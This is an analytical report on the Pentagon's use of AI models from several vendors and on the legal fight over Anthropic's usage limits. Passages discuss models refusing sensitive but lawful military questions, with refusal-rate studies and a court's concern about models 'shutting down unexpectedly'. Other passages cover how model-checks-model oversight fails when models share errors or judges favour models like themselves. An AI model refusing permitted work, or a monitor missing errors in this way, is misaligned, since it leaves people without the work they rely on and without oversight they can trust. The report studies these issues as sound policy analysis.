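The best defense of these experiments is that a buyer needs to know which model is better, not exactly how good each one is. A flaw that affects every model equally doesn't change the ranking. The planning test offers some support for this, since its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from a Google judge and 0.95 with the ranking produced without a word limit.

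However, a ranking holds only for the conditions of the test. In Payne's study, Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was one. It also used tactical nuclear weapons more often than any other model in those games, while a slightly newer Claude was among the least forceful models in the Jensen test. Rankings are most useful for eliminating weak candidates for a specific job. The planning test doesn't show whether Grok or Claude is better, but both clearly outscored the models that scored around 0.30.

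The Pentagon could learn more from this work than outsiders can, because it has the government versions of the models. The full planning test is public, so evaluators could run it on GenAI.mil and on the classified networks. But developers can now train on the questions, which is why Jensen and colleagues kept most of their 2025 scenarios private. The Pentagon could avoid this problem by using the published method with its own scenarios. Army Futures Command has already built a test called MilBench, which, according to Johns and colleagues, measures knowledge of the Army but not whether a model respects legal and ethical limits.

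## Why use several vendors, and how are their models combined?

For more than a year, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. In September 2026, Emil Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". The Pentagon now has agreements with eight companies, and under the June presidential memorandum it must bring in models from multiple vendors.

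### The reasons officials give

Michael's main argument is that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". He said troops would have been worse off if the Pentagon's only model had come from a company that fell behind. This is a good argument for keeping several models installed, but a weaker one for replacing one model with another, because a replacement that takes months to install may no longer be in the lead when it arrives. The best models also perform similarly. In the planning test that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues published in October, models from Meta, xAI and Anthropic scored too closely to rank. An agency therefore gains little from always having the top model, and more from not being tied to a vendor that falls far behind.

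A single supplier might also go bankrupt, suffer a security breach or reject the government's terms. The effect is usually gradual, because a model installed on the Pentagon's own network keeps running without the vendor, although it gets no updates. A sudden loss is more likely if officials discover a serious flaw and have to stop using the model the same day. A second vendor then helps only if its model already has security approval and staff have tried it on the same work.

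Officials also say models suit different jobs. Michael said ChatGPT and Grok "each have different attributes depending on the mission". The best public evidence for this concerns refusals. When FitzGerald and colleagues put sensitive military questions to 31 models, OpenAI's models answered far fewer than xAI's or Google's. But models from one company can differ just as much, so an agency could get some of this variety from a single vendor.

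Finally, competition gives the buyer leverage. The Pentagon had little in February 2026. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior official conceded the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" on specialized government work. By May the Pentagon had signed up other suppliers, and an official told Bloomberg, in the story The Star also ran, that it wanted no single company in a favored position. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that defense AI startups were also suddenly getting calls from generals, combatant commanders and investors.

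The Pentagon has not published what it pays for each model, so outsiders can't tell whether competition lowered prices. The clearest gain from using several vendors was the ability to drop one. The removal of Claude shows both the value of that ability and the drawbacks of using it.

### How the Pentagon moved off Claude

Hegseth's order of March 3, 2026 set a six-month deadline for the phase-out, which the Pentagon narrowly missed. On September 10, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or something else.

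On October 11, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that Claude had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, adds that the replacements came from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar is a good source on Maven, which his company makes, but a weaker one on classified systems that other companies run. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it moved the last 10%. So the migration is finished for Maven and probably for most other classified systems, but the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was still using Anthropic's Mythos in August.

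Maven probably switched away from Claude between May and July. Bloomberg reported in May that the military still relied heavily on Claude in Maven, and by September Michael was describing the change as months old. Some users left Claude sooner. On March 20, a Marine Corps colonel, citing the Pentagon's guidance, told Rozouvan and Barton that his service would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

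This was faster than many people had expected. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a story by Reuters, one contractor said recertifying the systems that ran on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Cameron Stanley, then the head of CDAO, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

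Three things may explain the speed. Maven itself already had approval, so assessors may have needed to look only at the new models and their connections. Some of the new models may have run on clouds that DISA had already authorized. Officials may also have used the Barrier Removal Board to shorten the reviews. Either of the first two reasons would mean that a well-prepared agency can change models in a few months. A future buyer can learn much less from the speed if officials cut the reviews short, because some of the work may not have been done.

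### What had to be redone

In early March, Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Maven used many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. A workflow is a chain of automated steps, such as pulling reports from a database, summarizing them and putting the result on a map. A source told Reuters that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software.

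Developers also faced losing agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data, according to Air Force Times. Others lost Claude Code, which people across the Pentagon used for programming. An official said that some staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for searches of large datasets that Claude used to do. A second vendor's model would have given those staff a better fallback than a spreadsheet.

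Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that each connection between Claude and another system had to be removed separately, and that every replacement needed a security review before it could be used on a classified system. An expert quoted in the article called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

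People also slowed the migration away from Claude. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows on Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement. Contractors had to choose between committing to a rival and removing Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. Keeping Claude easy to restore was sensible for each contractor but slowed the overall migration.

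### What users said about the change

The staff, former officials and contractors who spoke to Reuters in March generally thought Claude was better than the alternatives. One contractor called Claude "the best" and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. The contractor also said career IT staff hated the order because they had only just made operators comfortable with AI. By September, Michael was saying the transition had "been great".

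These accounts are compatible, because the people who complained in March were comparing Claude with the rival models available then, and Michael was talking about later ones. The March sources, most of them anonymous, had also spent months getting used to Claude and were losing work they had built on it. Nobody has published results from the same task before and after the switch, which would settle the question.

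Sankar said the change had no operational impact, but Maven probably changed models after the most intense weeks of the campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the campaign's first 24 hours. The campaign was under way by early March and included 13,000 strikes over 38 days. The Pentagon was prudent to keep the old model through the hardest period, but this means the switch did not test whether the military could lose a model in the middle of a major operation.

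### What several vendors cost

Each additional vendor needs its own security approval. ChatGPT and Grok each took more than 200 days from announcement to launch on GenAI.mil, although not all of that time went to approvals. More vendors also mean more testing. If an office uses AI for ten tasks and each vendor releases a new model every two months, the office has 60 combinations of task and model to test each year with one vendor and 240 with four. Each vendor's contract also has terms that someone must read and enforce, and Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon has not added legal staff to match its eight vendors.

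Using several models also requires more training. Scientific American explains that each model fails in its own way, and that operators learn its quirks by trial and error. Someone who splits their time equally among three models gets a third of the practice with each. Kane and Chaudhry add that when nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and then bypass it.

A second vendor makes it less likely that the Pentagon will be left without a model, but it also gives attackers another company to break into. If each vendor had, say, a 2% chance per year of a breach that exposes military data, and the breaches were independent, the yearly chance of at least one breach would rise from 2% with one vendor to about 15% with eight. The increase would be smaller if each vendor handled only part of the data. Still, an office with very sensitive data might reasonably choose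 two vendors over eight.

Most of the benefit of using several vendors comes from adding the second, because the agency no longer depends on one company. A third or fourth vendor adds less protection, and each one adds to the cost of approval, testing and training. An agency could hold agreements with eight companies but install and test only two or three models for each job.

### A menu or an assigned model

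The simplest way to decide which of several models answers is to let staff choose from a menu. GenAI.mil now offers one with Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and the Army's Ask Sage workspace also has models from different developers. An official told Vincent that the Pentagon wants an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", and a menu helps because staff can switch to another product the same day.

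The menu works less well for getting the best answer, because users tend to stay with the product they know and often can't tell which of two answers is accurate. A careful user can ask two models the same question and compare the answers, but that takes twice as long.

An office can also become locked in to one vendor through the tools it builds, even when its portal offers several models. ChatGPT Mil includes custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a user has set up with instructions and files for a repeated job. An office that builds 30 of them for its paperwork can still open Gemini from the same portal, but it would have to rebuild the 30 tools there. Developers who had built agents on Claude faced a similar problem on a larger scale.

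Under the second method, someone assigns a model to each task in advance. Maven appears to work this way, since Sankar said that the people who build AI applications pick the models. A soldier who opens an application uses the model its builder chose. The builder can test several models on that one job, which most portal users would not do. An office that asks about explosives every day, for example, could avoid a model that refuses most such questions, even if it writes the best summaries.

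How well models are matched to tasks depends on the builder's tests, which the builder has to repeat when a new model comes out. The Pentagon's trial of rival models could have produced a central list of which model to use for each task, but no such list is public.

### Automatic routing

A router is a program that chooses a model for each prompt. One kind predicts how hard each prompt is, then sends easy prompts to a small, cheap model and hard prompts to a large one. Another kind, called a cascade, gives every prompt to the cheap model first. A scoring program then estimates whether the answer is reliable and, if it isn't, passes the prompt to a stronger model.

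The savings can be large. Suppose the large model costs 10 cents per prompt, the small one costs 1 cent, and 70% of prompts are easy. Sending everything to the large model costs 10 cents per prompt. A perfect router costs an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10, or 3.7 cents. A cascade costs 4 cents, because the small model also tries the hard prompts and fails. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that a cascade could match the best single model of the time while cutting costs by up to 98% on some tasks.

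These calculations leave out the importance of the question, and in military work an easy question can be important. A router might send "Is this building a school?" to the weakest model because the question is short and looks simple. A router for operational use would need to weigh the harm of a wrong answer as well as the difficulty of the prompt. It should also record which model answered, because investigators could not otherwise trace a mistake to its source.

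A faulty router can make good models look bad. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT to choose between faster and slower versions of its own models. The router broke for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result.

### Voting and checking

In a vote, several models answer the same question and software takes the most common answer. Suppose three models each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The vote is wrong when at least two models err. Exactly two err 2.7% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9), and all three err 0.1% of the time (0.1³), so the vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for each model alone.

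Majority voting among models suits questions with a few fixed answers, such as whether a vehicle in a report is a tank or a truck. It is hard to apply to a plan or an intelligence summary, because no two models will write the same text. A vote can also discard the best answer if two models miss a detail that the third notices. For serious questions, it may be more useful to treat disagreement as a warning and give the case to a person.

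The other approach is to have one model write the answer and another check it. The checker might compare each statement in a summary with the source documents, or look for a legal limit that was overlooked in a plan. Checking is often easier than writing because the checker has a specific claim to compare with a specific document.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries and 100 contain a serious error. A checker that catches 80% of the errors misses 20. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 good summaries, staff have 125 flagged summaries to review instead of 1,000. But if the checker tends to miss the same things as the model that wrote the summaries and catches only 40% of the errors, 60 bad summaries get through. Staff may trust those summaries more because they passed a check.

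Agencies will be tempted to have one model check another's work wherever AI produces work faster than people can review it. Sankar said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If one person does all of it, they have an average of about 14 seconds per strike. That is too short to study the evidence for a target, so a second model may end up doing most of the reviewing. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

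The table shows what is publicly known about the US military's use of each method in early December 2026.

| Method | Who or what chooses | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | The user | GenAI.mil, with three products; the Army's workspace |
| Assigned model | The person who builds the application | Maven, according to Sankar; no public department-wide list |
| Routing | A program, for each prompt | None known across vendors; companies use it within their own products |
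| Voting | The majority of the models' answers | None known; researchers have tested it |
| Checking | A second model reviews the first | None known; researchers use models to grade other models |

Some of the last three may be in use without public notice, particularly on classified networks. For example, a developer building a workflow in Maven could add a checking step without anyone announcing it.

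### Interchangeable interfaces, different behavior

All of these methods are easier with a modular open architecture, which divides a system into parts that connect through published interfaces. An agency can then replace one part without rebuilding the others. Section 4401 of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires major weapons programs to use this approach as far as practicable, partly to keep the original manufacturer from controlling every upgrade.

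Programs use a language model mainly through an API, a set of rules for sending requests from one program to another. An application sends its prompt to a gateway, a program between the application and the models. The gateway checks the user's permissions, converts the prompt into the format the chosen vendor requires, and records the exchange. It then returns the answer in a standard format. An administrator can change models by editing a setting in the gateway. The application needs no new code, and the logins, data connections and records stay in place.

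But the gateway only guarantees that a prompt reaches the new model and an answer comes back. The answer may be longer, arrange a table differently or leave out a warning that the old model always gave. An automated workflow may fail if its next step needs a list and the new model returns a paragraph. Staff may also have to adjust their prompts for the new model, as users did in the Pentagon's trial.

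Refusals can cause more serious trouble. An agency could use the gateway to switch from Grok to a GPT model in a minute, then find that part of its work had stopped because the new model refused sensitive questions that Grok had answered. A step that receives a refusal instead of a summary might even pass the refusal along as the summary.

A regression test shows which prompts stop working when an agency switches models. It is a saved set of real tasks with a description of an acceptable answer to each. Before the switch, staff run the set on the new model, correct the prompts that fail, and run it again. The agency has to own the tasks, the prompts and the records of past answers. If they belong to the vendor or the integrator, the agency would have to recreate them when it has the least time to do so.

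An agency that uses an integrator can gain the freedom to change models while becoming more dependent on the integrator's software. In March 2026, the Pentagon reportedly decided to make Palantir's Maven a "program of record", a status that makes it easier to adopt across the military, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Sankar told CBS that the ability to choose and switch models has been driving Palantir's commercial growth. Palantir benefits from competition among model developers because it can offer all their models. Maven also contains the workflows and the connections to military data, so replacing Palantir would probably take much longer than replacing Claude did.

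### When models make the same mistakes

Two vendors protect an agency against a wrong answer only if their models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each err on 10% of questions. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of questions. If the errors are correlated, the rate is higher:

P(both wrong) = p² + r·p(1−p)

Here p is each model's error rate and r is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means one model's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions. The formula gives the same result as if the two models always succeeded or failed together on a share r of the questions and were independent on the rest. At r = 0.6, it gives 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%.

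The table applies the formula to several correlations. The last column uses the same assumption for a vote among three models.

| Correlation r | Both of two models wrong | Chance that the second is wrong when the first is | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% | 4.2% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% | 7.1% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% | 8.6% |
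| 1 | 10.0% | 100% | 10.0% |

A vote among three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 lowers the error rate from 10% to only 7.1%, at three times the cost. Shared errors are more common on harder questions. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. If two models each err on 30% of questions, both are wrong 9% of the time when their errors are independent, and nearly 22% of the time when the correlation is 0.6.

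Research suggests that different models' errors are substantially correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder for a buyer to get the best models and also have them make different errors.

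The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, while r in the formula measures how often they are wrong on the same questions. Both matter because software that compares two answers can detect an error only if the answers differ. If r is 0.6 and the models match in 60% of their shared errors, they give the same wrong answer to 3.8% of questions. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, this would happen on only 0.3% of questions.

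In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap, adjusting for accuracy. They found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. A model from the same vendor is therefore a poor choice for checking another model's output, and one from a different vendor may be only somewhat better.

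The 2026 military tests give indirect evidence both for and against using a second vendor. The models nearly all agreed on whether a country should build nuclear weapons, so a second vendor would have added almost nothing on that question, but it could have added something on how far to escalate a crisis, where the models differed. In the planning test, the models shared a weakness on requirements that called for judgment, so they would not reliably correct each other's plans.

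Models from different vendors can make the same errors, partly because developers train them on much of the same public text and use similar methods. Other errors come from the information that an agency supplies. If a military database lists a clinic as a supply depot, three models that read the database will probably all identify it as a depot, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The agency can correct this kind of error by using a different source of information, but not by using a different vendor.

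Outages can be correlated in the same way. Two models that run on the same cloud will both stop if the cloud fails, and a fault in Maven could cut users off from every model inside it. An agency that wants a reliable backup should check that the backup runs on different infrastructure.

Evaluators can measure the correlation between two models' errors using tests they already need to run. Suppose each model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and both are wrong on 50 of them. The joint error rate is 5%, so the correlation is (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or about 0.44. This calculation can change which model is worth buying. If a second model has the same 10% error rate as the first and a correlation of 0.6 with it, both are wrong on 6.4% of questions. If the second model has a 12% error rate but a correlation of only 0.2, both are wrong on about 3%. An agency that wants a checker or a backup should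 therefore score models in pairs, since the best partner for the top model may rank well below second place.

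## What happens when a vendor limits how its model may be used?

An agency also needs a second model if it can't agree on terms with the maker of the first. The Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree in February 2026. Anthropic wanted to keep Claude off limits for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which the D.C. Circuit described as warfare in which Claude could identify a target, determine that the criteria for an attack were met and launch the strike by itself. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon stopped buying from the company and labeled it a supply chain risk. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the label was legal.

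### How the talks failed

Anthropic's limits already applied while the military was using Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited the two disputed uses. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave it a top secret facility clearance while those limits were in place.

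In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with the Pentagon's Emil Michael. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

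Two episodes made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander would reasonably see having to call a supplier during an operation as a serious obstacle. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, the law or the morality of the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

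On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses or be designated a supply chain risk. He said the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. It is hard to reconcile calling Claude a danger to national security with treating it as essential.

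Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, a ban that would have covered work unrelated to defense.

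Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and the Pentagon spent the following months moving its classified work to other models.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress first passed in the 2011 defense authorization act, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, from 2018, gives agency heads a similar power over information technology. Challenges under section 4713 must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

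| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible source of the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or acting to "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or acting to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
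| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by 2 to 1 |

The difference in wording explains part of the split. A court could consistently find that Anthropic is not an adversary under the older law but is a person who might manipulate a product under the newer one. But the two courts contradict each other on the Constitution.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not dispute that its response would discourage speech, and the parties mainly argued about why it had acted.

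Lin relied mostly on the government's own words. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". In a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had risen.

The government then had to show that it would have taken the same action if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that it had not shown this. The limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government also feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, which Lin took as a concession that the company could not have avoided punishment by signing. This inference is weaker than her others, since the Pentagon might have trusted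 Anthropic more if it had signed.

Lin also found that the government had violated due process, because Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. She thought an earlier chance to respond would have mattered, because Anthropic could have quickly corrected Michael's belief that the company could disable Claude during an operation.

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts such as hidden malicious code, not against a company openly insisting on a contract term. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress, as the law requires, why milder measures would not work. The government conceded that he had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

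The punishment that Lin found illegal went beyond choosing another vendor. She wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and did not require it to use Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit gave early signs that it saw the matter differently. In April, three of its judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets vital AI during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

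Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, and Rao joined it. The statutory question was whether someone must have bad intentions to be a supply chain risk. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, reports that the majority disagreed and that its test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*" it does it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow, neither of which requires malice or secrecy. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is controlling the product so as to deny a function to the user.

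The majority then found enough evidence that Claude met the test. It cited the model's trained refusals and the question about the overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

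This is a real danger, but accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed it, because signing a contract does not change how a model was trained. OpenAI had reached an agreement with the Pentagon, yet its public models refused more often than Anthropic's in tests by FitzGerald and colleagues. The majority's concern about refusals therefore only weakly supports singling out Anthropic, though it is a good reason to test every vendor's model.

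On free speech, the majority relied on the timeline, according to an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract in July 2025 even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only once the talks had broken down. The majority therefore concluded, despite Hegseth's "pungent" language, that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused to accept a contract term.

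Lin had considered the same sequence and thought the government was bargaining with Anthropic in private while punishing it in public for its criticism. The timeline alone doesn't show which court is right, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a public criticism and the company's final answer on the contract. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, since it describes Anthropic's behavior in the press as a source of risk separate from the contract terms. That supports Lin's view that Anthropic's speech played some part, but it is harder to say whether the Pentagon would have acted the same way without that speech.

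The majority also rejected the due process claim. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice when there is an urgent national security need, and the Pentagon had told Anthropic its reasons promptly and let it contest them afterward.

### The dissent and what has happened since

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and with subversion "carried out through deceptive means". She also objected that, under the majority's definitions, a contractor that can enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable would make manipulation a certainty rather than a risk. She did not reach the free speech question because she thought the statute decided the case in Anthropic's favor.

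The statute's text supports both sides in part. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 although the older law had "an adversary", which supports the majority. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, and courts often read a general word in light of the specific ones before it. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) uses legislative history to argue that Congress's own words contradict the majority's dictionary reading.

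Henderson's point about consequences is persuasive. Almost any software license restricts what the customer may do, and many vendors can enforce their restrictions technically. If having enforceable restrictions is enough to justify designating a vendor, the law hardly limits whom the Pentagon may designate, and vendors have to rely on the Pentagon's restraint.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In the petition, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also says that Hegseth justified skipping advance notice in "a single conclusory sentence" and that an American company got less protection than suspected foreign terrorist organizations do. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary,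 was among those who supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

The court had not announced a decision on rehearing by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to predict from. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. No settlement appears to be public. Miller's (2026) *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reports that the Pentagon had turned down Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation in early June.

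Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain for now under section 4713, so Michael was right when he posted after Lin's ruling that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, reports that the government acknowledged in the California case that defense contractors may use Claude in their commercial work. Civilian agencies could use Anthropic's products again after Lin's order in March, and GSA restored them on April 3.

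The broader ban would have cost Anthropic far more than its Pentagon contract, worth at most $200 million over two years. The company told Lin that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts. Other vendors negotiating with the Pentagon now know that refusing a term can endanger their commercial business as well as the contract.

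### What other vendors accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. By the company's account, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI kept several protections:

- The models run only in the cloud and not on weapons or other equipment in the field.
- OpenAI operates its own safeguards around them.
- OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved.

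Hosting the model only in the cloud makes some autonomous weapons impractical, because a drone that loses its connection can no longer use the model. But it does not rule out all autonomous weapons, since a model in a data center could still choose targets for a weapon that stays connected.

Critics said the wording on surveillance was too loose, and OpenAI revised the agreement within days. The new text prohibits intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the NSA, would need a separate contract change before using the system. The word "intentionally" could still allow the system to be used on information about Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else.

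According to Lin's order, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that leaked to the press. He was criticizing a rival that had just won the business his company had lost, and outsiders can't check his judgment because nobody has published a test of the safeguards.

xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses on classified systems even before the break with Anthropic, without announcing comparable protections. Google's classified agreement, according to press accounts from April, allows any lawful government purpose. It reportedly adds that the model should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over lawful operations, and Google must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

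If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI and Google got language on the same two subjects Anthropic cared about, but it differs from Anthropic's in who decides what it means. Anthropic's limits would have applied even to surveillance that the government's lawyers considered legal, while the other companies' terms largely follow the law as it stands. The texts of the May agreements for classified networks remain unpublished, so it is unclear how much of this carried over into them.

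### What "any lawful use" means in practice

When a contract allows any lawful use, the Pentagon's own lawyers normally decide what is lawful. On a classified network the vendor can't see what the model is doing, so it is unlikely to find out about a use it would dispute. A person harmed by an unlawful use might sue, but would first have to learn that the model was involved.

The permission also changes whenever the rules do. US law does not generally prohibit autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main rule on them is its own directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon can revise that directive without asking Congress, so a vendor that relies on it has less protection than one whose contract spells out the prohibited use.

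Even when the clause permits a lawful task, the model may refuse it or do it badly. If the Pentagon wants a model that reliably answers questions about weapons, it has to specify that and test for it.

### Promises, safeguards and off switches

A vendor can restrict use through a promise in the contract, a technical safeguard, or the power to switch the model off. The Pentagon and the courts often discussed these together, but a vendor can have any one without the others. The June presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, affects each differently.

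| Tool | Anthropic before the break | OpenAI, by its own account | Effect of NSPM-11's rule against disabling or secretly changing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise in the contract | Two prohibited uses | All lawful purposes, with wording on surveillance | None directly |
| Technical safeguard | Trained refusals; a monitor that could not block anything | Safeguards that the company runs in the cloud | Material changes need the government's approval |
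| Power to switch off | None once the model was installed | Not public | Prohibited for systems that agencies depend on |

A customer's promise to limit how it uses a model is effective only to the extent that the vendor can detect and punish a breach. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so in practice it relied on the Pentagon's good faith. NSPM-11's rule about disabling systems does not affect such promises, because they don't change the software. The obstacle to them is Hegseth's January order to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

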